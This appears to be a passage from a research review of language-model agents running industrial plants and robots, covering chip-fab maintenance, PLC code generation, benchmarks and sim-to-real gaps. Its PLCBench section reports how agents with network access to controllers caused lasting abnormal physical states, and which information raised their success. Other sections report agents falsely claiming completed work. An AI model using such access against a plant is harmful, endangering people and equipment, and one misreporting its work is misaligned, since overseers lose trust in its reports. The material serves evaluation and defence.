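| Samsung: recovery time cut to about a third | The original recovery time, the types of fault, and whether the plant was real |

### Maintenance has no command to send

Software can schedule maintenance, stop the machine and order the parts, but it can't unscrew the chamber lid or wipe residue off the walls by sending SECS/GEM messages. An agent with full write access would still need a person or a robot to do that work.

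On 1 September 2026, Samsung's chip division set up a permanent team to develop robots for this kind of work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026) reports that the robots' first job will probably be equipment maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers now do. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, also names preventive maintenance as the expected first target.

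The work is at an early stage. The team is deciding where robots will travel and work and how the plant should store parts. Part locations and maintenance procedures vary between machines, so Samsung has to standardise the procedures before it can introduce robots. People in the industry told Korea JoongAng Daily that the result might resemble Dextro, a robot Lam Research launched in 2024. Dextro works alongside technicians and does repetitive jobs such as installing, fastening and cleaning parts that wear out.

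A chip plant is an easier place for robots than a home or a building site because its routes and equipment are fixed. TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028* reports that Samsung wants driverless vehicles, mobile robots and robotic arms in its chip plants by 2028. It also reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will try out Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics. Intel has an inspection robot called Chip. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* suggests that technicians could one day use Chip to turn valves remotely, if Intel added an arm.

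Nobody outside these companies can yet judge how well such robots work. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) noted in late November that the available information on Samsung's robots didn't cover how long tasks take, how often people step in, or how humanoids compare with the equipment already doing the same jobs.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have yet to agree on even a common charging standard for mobile robots. EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot Charging* (2026) describes talks between working-level staff, with no approved specification or schedule. In November, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned chip fabs*, reported that the companies were working on the standard and called this an alliance, as did Uko (2026) in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize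 robot charging*. A standard would let one plant use robots from several manufacturers, which would help most at older plants, where people still carry wafer boxes by hand.

The companies' targets are much more ambitious. The Korea Herald (2026) reported that Samsung plans to make all its factories AI-driven by 2030, including those that don't make chips, with agents for quality, production and logistics and a gradual introduction of humanoid robots. That leaves Samsung about four years to get from mapping robot routes to a plant that largely runs itself. SK hynix also wants an autonomous chip plant by 2030. Bradley and colleagues expect Intel's supporting facilities to reach "lights-out" operation in 2029 or 2030, still under human oversight.

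### Factorio and a chip plant, item by item

The Factorio agents could struggle with a layout of a few machines, even though the game leaves out most of what makes a chip plant difficult. The last column shows whether a better simulator could close each gap.

| | Factorio | Chip plant | Could a simulator close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the true state | A function returns a machine's exact contents and status | Sensors cover part of each process, and some defects appear only in the final electrical test | Yes, by hiding information |
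| Random variation | Identical machines make identical parts | Results vary between machines, between wafers and across one wafer | Yes, with data on real variation |
| Cost and delay of a trial | Model fees and seconds or minutes | About $1,000 and half a day for one etching trial, and months for a finished chip | Mostly, by charging for trials and delaying results |
| Ability to reset | Anyone can reload a saved game | Nobody can put etched material back, though engineers can redo a few steps, such as printing a pattern | Yes, by forbidding reloads |
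| Tolerances | A machine fits on the grid or it doesn't | Often a few nanometres or less | Only if the physics is accurate enough |
| Wear | Ore runs out, but machines stay as good as new | Parts erode and chamber walls collect residue, so the same recipe gives changing results | Partly, where the plant has measured the wear |
| Quality of records | Exact counts of everything the factory makes | Inconsistent names, missing entries and faulty sensors | Yes, with real or deliberately damaged records |
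| Physical upkeep | A function call places or removes a machine | People clean, repair and replace parts | No, apart from the scheduling |

Variation and tight tolerances matter so much because errors accumulate. Suppose a chip needs 500 steps, any of which can ruin it independently. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the share of good chips is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

If each of the 500 steps in making a chip has a 99.99% yield, the overall yield is 95%. Every gear a Factorio agent makes is perfect, so the agent never has to find the one step in 500 whose yield has slipped from 99.99% to 99%.

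Programmers could add some of this to the game fairly easily. For example, one gear in a hundred could have a hidden fault that showed up only when the finished engine failed. The agent would then have to decide how many gears to inspect, and to trace the fault back to the machine that caused it. If that machine also got slowly worse and nobody could reload the game, the task would be much closer to an engineer's work, even with invented failure rates.

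A simulator of a particular plant needs data on that plant's own failure rates and drift, which chipmakers rarely publish. It also needs records that software can interpret. Bradley and colleagues write that consistent signal names and equipment descriptions sped up Intel's adoption of AI more than anything else did. Joo and Kim found much the same in their tests on plant records.

Chipmakers already simulate the part of the plant that most resembles Factorio. SK hynix uses a digital twin to test production flow and material movement without stopping the real plant (박, 2026, *삼성-SK “엔비디아 기술 활용 반도체 역량 강화”*, Dong-A Ilbo). An agent could practise dispatching in such a model, since queues and travel times are fairly easy to measure.

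The physics inside the machines is harder to simulate, and faster computers solve only part of the problem. In November 2026, Samsung reported that it had cut simulations of heat and deformation in chips from about a day to a minute or less (박, 2026, *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*). These simulations help develop chips, not run plants. A similar speedup in a process simulator would let an agent try thousands more recipes, but if the equations left out the residue on the chamber walls, every trial would have the same error.

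Kaushik's system comes with only a SECS/GEM emulator, whose machines change state every two seconds. The emulator can test whether an agent reads alarms correctly, but not whether a recipe change would improve a wafer.

A simulator would still not capture the physical work of maintenance. It could make an agent wait four hours for a technician and lose production in the meantime, and the agent could learn to schedule repairs sensibly. But the simulator couldn't show whether the technician, or one of Samsung's future robots, had fitted a new seal properly. Plant staff find that out when they pump the chamber down and run test wafers.

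## Language-model agents on industrial controllers

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run conveyors, ovens, tanks and much other machinery. A language-model agent can operate this equipment by calling functions that a PLC carries out. It can also write the PLC's program, in which case a mistake may recur whenever the same conditions do, long after the agent has finished.

### A production line described in sentences

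*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early system of operating agents that Xia, Jazdi and colleagues built at the University of Stuttgart. A user gives a task in ordinary language, such as fetching a white plastic cylinder from storage, and the agents turn it into steps on a physical production line.

PLCs store the state of a line as bits and numbers, which mean different things at different levels. The same change from 0 to 1 can mean that a motor is on, that a part has started to move or that a delivery is under way. The Stuttgart team wrote software that watches these values and adds a sentence to a time-stamped log whenever something relevant changes. Each agent receives only the events that concern it. Fetching the cylinder then works like this:

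1. A manager agent divides the request into subtasks and writes them to the log.
2. A sensor detects a carrier at the start of a conveyor, and the software logs this in words.
3. The operator agent for the storage station outputs a short reason and a function call, for example to run the conveyor forward for a set time.
4. The conveyor moves, and the next sensor event shows the agent whether the carrier has arrived.

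The operator agent's prompt describes the station's sensors, the functions it may call and a standard operating procedure in plain English. An engineer can therefore change how the line behaves by editing the prompt, whereas conventional automation would need reprogramming. But when something happened that the procedure didn't cover, the agents usually relied on common sense, and Xia and colleagues found that their responses were "not always accurate".

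To test the models, the team turned the log into cases, each pairing a prompt and its latest events with the function call that the model should produce. This measures whether a model picks the right command at a given moment, but not whether the cylinder arrives. Because each case is separate, the test also can't measure how one wrong command would change what follows. The models date from 2024, so the system is now mainly of historical interest.

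### Trying a recovery plan in simulation first

Written procedures cover faults less well than any other situation. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used language models to plan the return to normal operation after a fault, and checked every step in simulation before accepting it.

One design represents the plant as a finite-state machine, which is a list of the conditions the plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. One agent proposes a series of moves, a simulation carries them out, and a validator rejects any that break the rules. After a rejection, a second agent rewrites the prompt to point out the mistake, and the first agent tries again. If the attempts run out, the design hands control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

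The test used 180 randomly generated state machines with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 moves. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five rounds of correction. The retries may account for much of that. Suppose a model found a valid route in only 60% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in six would be

1 − 0.4⁶ = 99.6%.

A conventional search algorithm would also be guaranteed to find a route through 25 known states, and could do so in a fraction of a second. The perfect score is therefore better evidence for the validator's checks than for the language model. A model would be more useful for a fault that nobody had mapped in advance, but then the validator would have no complete list of permitted moves to check against.

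The second experiment used a small physical laboratory kit with two heaters. The model set the heaters' power to hold a target average temperature while a lasting disturbance affected the two sides unequally. It performed about as well as conventional PID control, and the correction loop was critical. Its failures included ignoring instructions and crudely approximating the equations for heating. Equal performance gives a plant little reason to switch from PID, which is far cheaper to run and doesn't misread instructions.

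### SemaPLC: controller code that has to run

A PLC program can compile without errors and still do the wrong thing. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, give an example from a refinery. A flow controller should use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the flow sensor has failed, and the sensor fault takes priority. One of the older code-writing systems in their comparison produced a program with this flaw, reduced here to its core:

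```
IF sensor_fault THEN setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF low_flow     THEN setpoint := 500;  END_IF;
```

A PLC runs its program from top to bottom, so when both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the value set by the first and the controller uses 500, even though each line looks right by itself.

SemaPLC, developed mainly at the Chinese appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA, also got this task wrong at first, using 2,500 for both conditions. It found the mistake by loading a test copy of the program onto a live PLC runtime (software that executes the program as a controller would) and simulating a low flow, which produced 2,500 instead of the required 500. The agent then corrected the code and repeated the checks.

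SemaPLC accepts a program only after the agent has reviewed the code against the written requirement, a compiler has built it with the rest of the plant's project, and the runtime has executed it with test inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier results, because even a small change can break working code. The software also compares the agent's claims of success with the log of its tool calls, and treats a claim without a matching record as unchecked. This rule would have caught the invented setpoint changes in Joo and Kim's live runs. After two repairs fail to pass the same check, SemaPLC can report the task as incomplete.

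The researchers compared it with three earlier systems, using seven language models. The table shows the average over all seven and the result for GPT-5.5, the strongest.

| Test | SemaPLC, average | Best earlier system, average | SemaPLC with GPT-5.5 | Best earlier system with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 separate program units: share that pass | 72.6% | 63.9% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| 65 tasks in existing projects: share that compile | 89.4% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
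| The same 65 tasks: match with the correct outputs, out of 100 | 52.2 | 31.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 |

The checks helped weaker models much more than GPT-5.5, whose lead of about two points on the last test could be due to chance. Compiling was also a poor guide to whether a program behaved correctly. All of GPT-5.5's programs compiled, but they earned only about two-thirds of the possible score for correct outputs.

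A program gets a "pass" in the first row if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties that a formal checker tests. Each task has about five properties, so a program can pass with one of them violated, and that one could be an interlock. In other cases the test is too strict. The checker often can't determine whether a property holds, especially in programs with timers, and every undecided property is scored as a failure.

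Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for correct outputs rose from 23.1 without any checks to 54.1 with all three. Of the remaining 45.9 points, 24.4 were lost to wrong values, 18.2 to missing outputs and only 3.3 to programs that did not build or run. Most of the wrong values came from scenarios in which a measurement had gone beyond its limits, which is when the right response matters most. The score excludes alarm outputs.

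A wrong program can pass the agent's own tests, because the agent derives the expected outputs from its reading of the requirement and can write the same misreading into both the program and the tests. The benchmark instead compares the program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program. It requires exact matches, so it may also penalise harmless differences in timing. For a plant, the most useful number would be the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because an engineer can at least see that an incomplete task needs attention.

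The testing makes SemaPLC more expensive to run. On the 65 project tasks, it made about five times as many model requests as the earlier system Agents4PLC and cost about 50% more, although the typical time was similar, at just under six minutes.

KUKA already uses the system in its own engineering software, where it cut PLC development time by an average of 45%, according to reports from several internal projects. These reports are weaker evidence than a timed comparison would be, and KUKA and its parent company have an interest in the product. KUKA's internal deployment runs two DeepSeek models on its own computers to keep customers' plant data inside the company. They scored 54 and 57 on correct outputs, so keeping the data in-house means somewhat lower accuracy than using GPT-5.5.

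### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

Even a correct program does the wrong thing if a sensor gives it false readings. The Swedish research institute RISE tested whether agents would notice such a fault in a simulated sawmill, the trade publication Elektroniktidningen reported in November 2026. The agents monitored a timber-drying kiln and could diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the tested models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm.

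Slow sensor drift is hard to detect because every reading looks plausible. In an invented example, a kiln should dry timber to 18% moisture, but its sensor's error grows by 0.1 percentage points each hour. After 40 hours the sensor reads 4 points too high, so an agent that stops the kiln at a reading of 18% has dried the wood to 14%, which may be enough to crack it. An alarm set for readings below 8% or above 60% would not go off, and no single reading would differ much from the one before.

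An agent needs something to compare the sensor with to notice the drift, such as a second sensor, the weight of a sample board or the usual drying time for that kind of wood. Joakim Eriksson, who built RISE's simulator, similarly told Elektroniktidningen that the information an agent can get through its tools limits how well it can perform, and that the actions those tools allow limit how dangerous it can be.

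The result is hard to interpret without knowing what the agents could see. If their tools offered no second source of evidence, a human operator with the same screen would probably have missed the fault too. Overlooking evidence that was available would be a more serious weakness. The article doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or mention any comparison with an operator or conventional drift-detection software, and RISE does not appear to have published a fuller account. The test is still a useful warning because sensors drift in real plants, but it doesn't show how often current models would miss such a fault.

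RISE proposes attaching descriptions to industrial data that state what each sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable there. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system. Joo and Kim's tests on plant records support the idea. The descriptions would help less with slow drift, because a drifting value can stay within its reasonable range for a long time. Describing a sensor's location would help more if the description also listed which other sensors should agree with it.

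The kiln test is part of a project on connecting industrial control systems safely to modern IT. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, is funding the project with 11.8 million kronor until April 2029, so more detailed results may follow (Vinnova, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*).

### From access to physical effect

*PLCBench* (August 2026) tested whether an agent that can already reach a controller over the network can use that access to cause a lasting physical effect against the plant's interests. For this hardware-in-the-loop test, researchers connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes involving tanks and heat. Five models each had three attempts at every combination of controller and process, for 240 episodes in total. Each episode was limited to 100 actions or one hour.

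The agents received a description of the process and the objective, but not the details of the controller's interface or program. Each episode's score came from fixed rules applied to network records, controller data and the simulated process, and did not depend on what the agent claimed to have achieved.

| Stage | Episodes that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
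| Obtained a valid reading | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the control loop used | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

The interface stopped 98 episodes before the agent obtained a valid reading, 96 of them on the same two controllers. The overall success rate of 31% therefore depends heavily on the choice of hardware. In a separate test with a software controller and one common interface, the agent at least changed a relevant value in all 60 episodes.

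The process itself was the other obstacle. Of the 137 episodes in which the agent changed a relevant value, 62 did not sustain the objective. On the process with four connected tanks, where the agent had to hold two levels at once, only 11 of 33 such episodes succeeded. The controller may counteract the change, and its protective logic may also respond. As with the sputtering machine, an accepted command therefore does not establish that it had a physical effect.

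GPT-5.5 sustained the objective in 38 of its 48 episodes, while the other four models together managed 37 of 192. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process, but in all three attempts with only 9 of the 16. This is worrying for security because an attacker may need only one success, but a plant could not accept an operator that failed one time in five. These results also don't directly measure how often an agent would succeed in ordinary operation, where it would have documentation and a controller working towards the same goal.

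### Why more process information helped

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the agents more information about the process, including intermediate physical measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. They ran 90 episodes with this information and compared them with 90 matching episodes without it. Both sets used three of the processes and the two controllers that the agents could already read reliably.

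| | Basic view | Fuller view |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 90 | 90 |
| Changed a value that the control loop used | 86 | 89 |
| Sustained the objective | 38 | 57 |
| Success among episodes that changed a relevant value | 44.2% | 64.0% |

The fuller view hardly affected whether agents reached a relevant value, since nearly all of them did, but it helped afterwards. With only the basic view, an agent whose change has no visible effect can't easily tell whether it picked the wrong value, the controller is counteracting the change or the process is just slow. Intermediate measurements help it distinguish between these explanations, so it wastes fewer of its 100 actions. They would probably help an agent with a legitimate job in the same way, which fits Eriksson's remark about the kiln.

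The increase is 20 percentage points, or about 45% in relative terms, although *PLCBench* describes it as "about 20%". The matched design makes the comparison fairly convincing, but it can't show which kind of information mattered because the agents received several kinds at once.

The result suggests that defenders should separate access to detailed monitoring data from permission to change settings. Engineers need the data, but a program that only reads it doesn't need write access. The researchers also recommend restricting which computers can connect to a controller, checking each change against the current state of the process, and keeping safety protections out of reach of the same interface. They did not test these defences. An unfamiliar interface is a weak defence by itself, since GPT-5.5 still got valid readings from the two difficult controllers in 16 of 24 episodes.

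The experiment leaves out much of what would happen in a plant. No operator noticed the abnormal state and stepped in, no real equipment could break, and the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. In an October 2026 laboratory study by the consulting firm Booz Allen, language models moved real equipment with human approval.

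## Robots run by language models, and the work that needs hands

An agent that can change every value in a conveyor's controller still can't pull a jammed part off the belt. People disagree about how much this matters. Some think industry has already put its machines under software control, so an agent needs no body and can ask people to do the rest. Others think loading, cleaning, repair and improvisation can't be done through any software interface, which limits what an agent can run.

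### Who holds each view

The first view is common among people who expect AI to become far more capable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a future AI system that has no body but controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and gives people instructions. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, and concludes that a machine under competent control can already do skilled physical work.

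Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to automate physical work later than office and research work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and physical objects cause problems that files don't. In the meantime, AI systems would direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office staff moving to manual jobs. They call their paper a rough research note, and their guess is generous, because some of the gap between average and top firms comes from better equipment, which advice alone can't provide.

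Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, is trying a small version of this arrangement in a San Francisco shop. It gave an agent called Luna a credit card, a phone number and access to security cameras. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours, then advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone, Blooloop reports. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, but this incident database entry is AI-generated and so a weak source.

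The second view comes mostly from people who build robots or write about them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that handling objects with arms and hands was very hard for the first researcher to try it, in 1961, and has been for everyone since. The newsletter Understanding AI predicts that the practical problems of humanoid robots will take many more years, perhaps decades, to overcome. Nautilus reports that laboratories automated fixed protocols while the irregular work of research stayed manual. People still had to dilute Ginkgo's stock solutions and load the glass into the sputtering machine.

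These positions conflict less than they seem to. Brooks and the others are arguing about robots, and none of them denies that software can run a furnace. Anthropic, meanwhile, concedes that some machines are out of reach. In August 2026 it released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification through which it wants agents to operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. The company claims that the standard cuts the work of connecting a device from weeks or months to hours or minutes. But Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* that Alek Kemeny, who works on the standard, said not all existing equipment has a programming interface to connect to. The remaining dispute is over how long the other work will need people, and how much a plant can do without them until then.

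### How a language model directs a robot

Robots could let an agent do some of the manual work itself. The usual design resembles the one in an industrial plant, with a slow language model above fast software. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls the upper layer the orchestrator and the lower one the executor. If someone asks the robot to clear a table, the orchestrator might first issue an instruction to pick up the cup. The executor turns that instruction into joint angles and gripper positions, which ordinary control software converts into motor commands.

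The executor is often a vision-language-action model (VLA). Like many chatbots, a VLA can take camera images and a written instruction, but it outputs movements instead of text. For an arm, each output might be seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Developers train VLAs largely on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Legged robots usually have another kind of trained controller, which turns a command such as "forward at half a metre a second" into coordinated steps and keeps the robot upright.

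A language model is far too slow to balance a robot by itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models tested could give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation between commands to give the models all the time they needed, no model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

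### Butter-Bench: a delivery robot without arms

Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs wanted to test the orchestrator alone, so they used a wheeled robot simple enough to need no VLA. It had a tray but no arms, and its own software handled mapping, obstacle avoidance and short routes. The language model could drive, turn, take photos, view the map, go to a set of coordinates, return to the charger and exchange messages with people.

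The main task was to bring someone butter in an office, and five smaller tasks covered parts of the job. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks through a web page with the same tools, without having seen the building's layout.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Identify the bag that probably holds the butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
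| Notice that the user is not at their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models with 40%, against 95% for people. Each model had only 30 runs, and Gemini passed 12 while Claude Opus 4.1, in second place, passed 11, so the ranking means little. The gap between models and people is much too large to be chance. The human score for waiting is unreliable because the paper gives it as 67% in one place, 50% in another and 100% in a third.

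Some failures were social, as when Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking it. Models also made spatial errors on the kitchen task, where they picked points in a straight line to the target and ignored the walls. Claude scored 60% on that task, but the researchers judged this to be mostly luck, because its failed moves let the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within range.

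The stairs were a more serious hazard. Early in testing, models drove the robot towards them, but stopped once they were told that the robot had wheels. In one case a model moved closer to photograph the stairs and warn people about them, and drove over the edge.

Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training for robots, scored only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such training doesn't improve practical judgement. But it trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by only four runs, and it failed three of its full deliveries by asking too many questions.

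People succeeded with the same robot and nearly the same tools, so the hardware can't be the reason for the models' low scores. Butter-Bench also leaves out most of what hands do, because a person had to put the butter on the tray and take it off.

### Project Fetch: from half the time to a twentieth

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a language model helps people program a robot. Anthropic randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with the team's own control program, and finally with a program that found and retrieved the ball by itself.

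The Claude team completed 7 of the 8 tasks and the other team completed 6. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online, dismissed the easiest way to connect and needed a hint from the organisers. The other team wrote a control program faster, but the Claude team's program had live video and was easier to use.

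The Claude team also nearly caused an accident. They told the robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Later they trained their detector to recognise a green ball, but it struggled to find the ball on green artificial grass. Neither team's program fetched the ball.

Two teams are too few to separate Claude's effect from ordinary differences between people. Anthropic also points out that all eight employees used Claude daily, so losing it may have slowed one team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it.

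In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team, in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the start of each new task.

| | Four tasks that both human teams completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
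| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

A nineteenfold improvement on the faster team's time is significant even if people's times include some breaks and discussion. It makes Anthropic's claim about connecting devices within hours more believable, at least for a popular robot with public documentation.

Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the handheld controller had learned to nudge it gently, watch where it rolled and correct its course. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it. The robot was therefore capable of the task, which supports Binder's claim that hardware is not the main obstacle, though moving a beach ball is much less demanding for a machine than loosening a stuck bolt.

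### Better controllers help more than better models

Berman and colleagues tested newer models on several robots, mostly in simulation, and found that results depended as much on the robot and the type of control as on the model. When models directly controlled a robotic arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, even the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of them. On a subset of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image to identify the object there and get its distance.

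A VLA helped much more. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement the VLA proposed. On tasks familiar to the VLA, though, every language model made the results worse than the VLA achieved alone. Mythos Preview worsened them more than some older models did because it overrode good movements too often. The strongest models helped on three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself. Using a language model as a supervisor seems worthwhile when the VLA can't handle a task alone, provided the language model can recognize when that is the case.

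With a trained walking controller, models could steer a simulated robot dog through simple courses. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of 11 navigation tasks. No model could steer a real robot dog through one loop of an office corridor, whatever help it got. Models steered the robot past openings or wrongly concluded that it had turned a corner. One steered it into a bin, which the robot dragged for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a reflection of the target table in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

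Anthropic has since released new models, including the one that wrote the sputtering recipes, so these scores may already be too low. None of the tests took place in a factory, where a robot usually repeats a narrower job and engineers can control the surroundings.

### Why manual work is harder to hand over

Industrial arms have moved with great precision for half a century, as long as someone programmed every motion and each part lay exactly where it was supposed to be. They have difficulty handling objects that vary. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, attributes robots' clumsiness to perception, control and physics, according to Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*.

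Contact forces show how the three combine. To hold an object between two fingers, a gripper must press with a force N on each side such that

2·μ·N ≥ m·g,

where m is the object's mass, g is gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ measures the friction between finger and surface. Take an invented example, a 300-gram glass tube that cracks at 6 newtons. Dry, with μ = 0.5, it needs at least 2.9 newtons from each finger, and the robot has a comfortable margin. If the tube is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 7.4, so the robot will either drop the tube or break it. A photograph of the tube may look almost the same in both cases.

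Pulkit Agrawal of MIT was referring to this kind of physics when he told Quanta Magazine (2026) that, for robots to work like humans, "we have to master physics". But a robotics expert told Scientific American that robots spreading peanut butter use cameras to judge the force from how far the knife bends, and that this works far better than he had expected.

Soft objects are difficult for robots to handle because their shape changes during the job. Benjie Holson's challenges for robots in IEEE Spectrum include hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, which he guessed was 3 to 10 years away. Cables, hoses and rubber seals cause similar trouble in a plant. The robot's own gripper also often blocks its view of the part it is about to touch.

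Practice also takes time. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that tests with mobile robots take a lot of time to build and run. A robot that fits a seal correctly 20 times in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, because a robot that fails that often has about a 5% chance of such a streak. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, or 25 hours at five minutes each. A single robot has to make its attempts one after another, and each failure may damage the part or the robot.

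A humanoid can also be dangerous to people nearby. It has to throw a leg forward very fast when it loses its balance, and it falls if the power fails. Scientific American's interviewee therefore prefers arms on a wheeled base.

### Rebuilding the workplace for machines

Much of this difficulty arises because people designed workplaces for human hands. Binder replies that workplaces can change. Programming agents don't type on keyboards, and a robot doesn't have to grip a screwdriver if an engineer can mount the driver on its arm. Davidson and Hadshar similarly expect that many early robots will be humanoid because current equipment suits people, and that more specialised machines will take over later.

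Chip plants already use ceiling rails and Ginkgo already uses instrument carts, so neither needs a robot that can find its way around a cluttered room. Forlini reports that Anthropic is also working with manufacturers on devices that come with its hardware standard installed.

How quickly a robot pays for itself depends on how well it works. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would do so in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, but he assumes a future AI that can do whatever a human worker can. A robot that did a third of a person's work would save $10 an hour. If it also took up a quarter of a technician's time at $30 an hour, the saving would fall to $2.50 an hour, and the robot would need about 16 months of continuous work to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

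Rebuilding also works best for predictable jobs. An engineer can design a holder that always presents the glass at the same angle, or add a sensor that detects when it is missing. Cracked pipes, fallen tools and parts that jam in new ways are harder to design for. Adding robots also gives a plant more machines that can break.

Binder also responds to this, arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is reasonable as a count of working hours, but repairs, such as fixing the A-Lab's jammed racks, also have to happen at the right time. A plant might need human hands for only a few minutes a day and still have to keep someone on call for all 24 hours.

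## How transfer from simulation to real machines is measured

Robotics researchers have done the most detailed work on how well simulated scores predict real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical equipment, found that even robotics evaluations rarely report how simulated results relate to real ones.

### The same agent in both places

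The most direct check is to run one agent on one task in simulation and on the machine, under matching conditions, and subtract:

gap = simulated success rate − real success rate.

The gap between simulation and reality is the success rate in simulation minus the success rate on the real machine. An agent that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs and 70% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. A positive gap means the simulator was too easy, and a negative gap means it was too hard. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation, and nearly every robot policy did 7 to 14 points worse there than on the robot. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores were slightly higher in simulation.

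The gap can also differ between two policies in the same simulator. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that, in one task with a cup, a policy succeeded 37.5% of the time in simulation and 40% on the robot, a gap of −2.5 points. Another policy succeeded 73.75% of the time in simulation but 35% on the robot, a gap of almost 39 points. A developer who assumed that the first policy's gap applied to the second would have badly overestimated the second policy's success rate on the robot.

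*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot in a simulator, averages the gap between simulated and real results over all pairs and calls this average the mean bias error. It shows whether a simulator is generally too easy or too hard, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, so gaps of +30 and −30 points average to zero.

Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so the number of real runs usually limits how precisely a study can measure the gap between simulated and real success rates. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 real runs, its measured success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If its simulated success rate is 90%, the true gap could be from about 2 to 44 percentage points.

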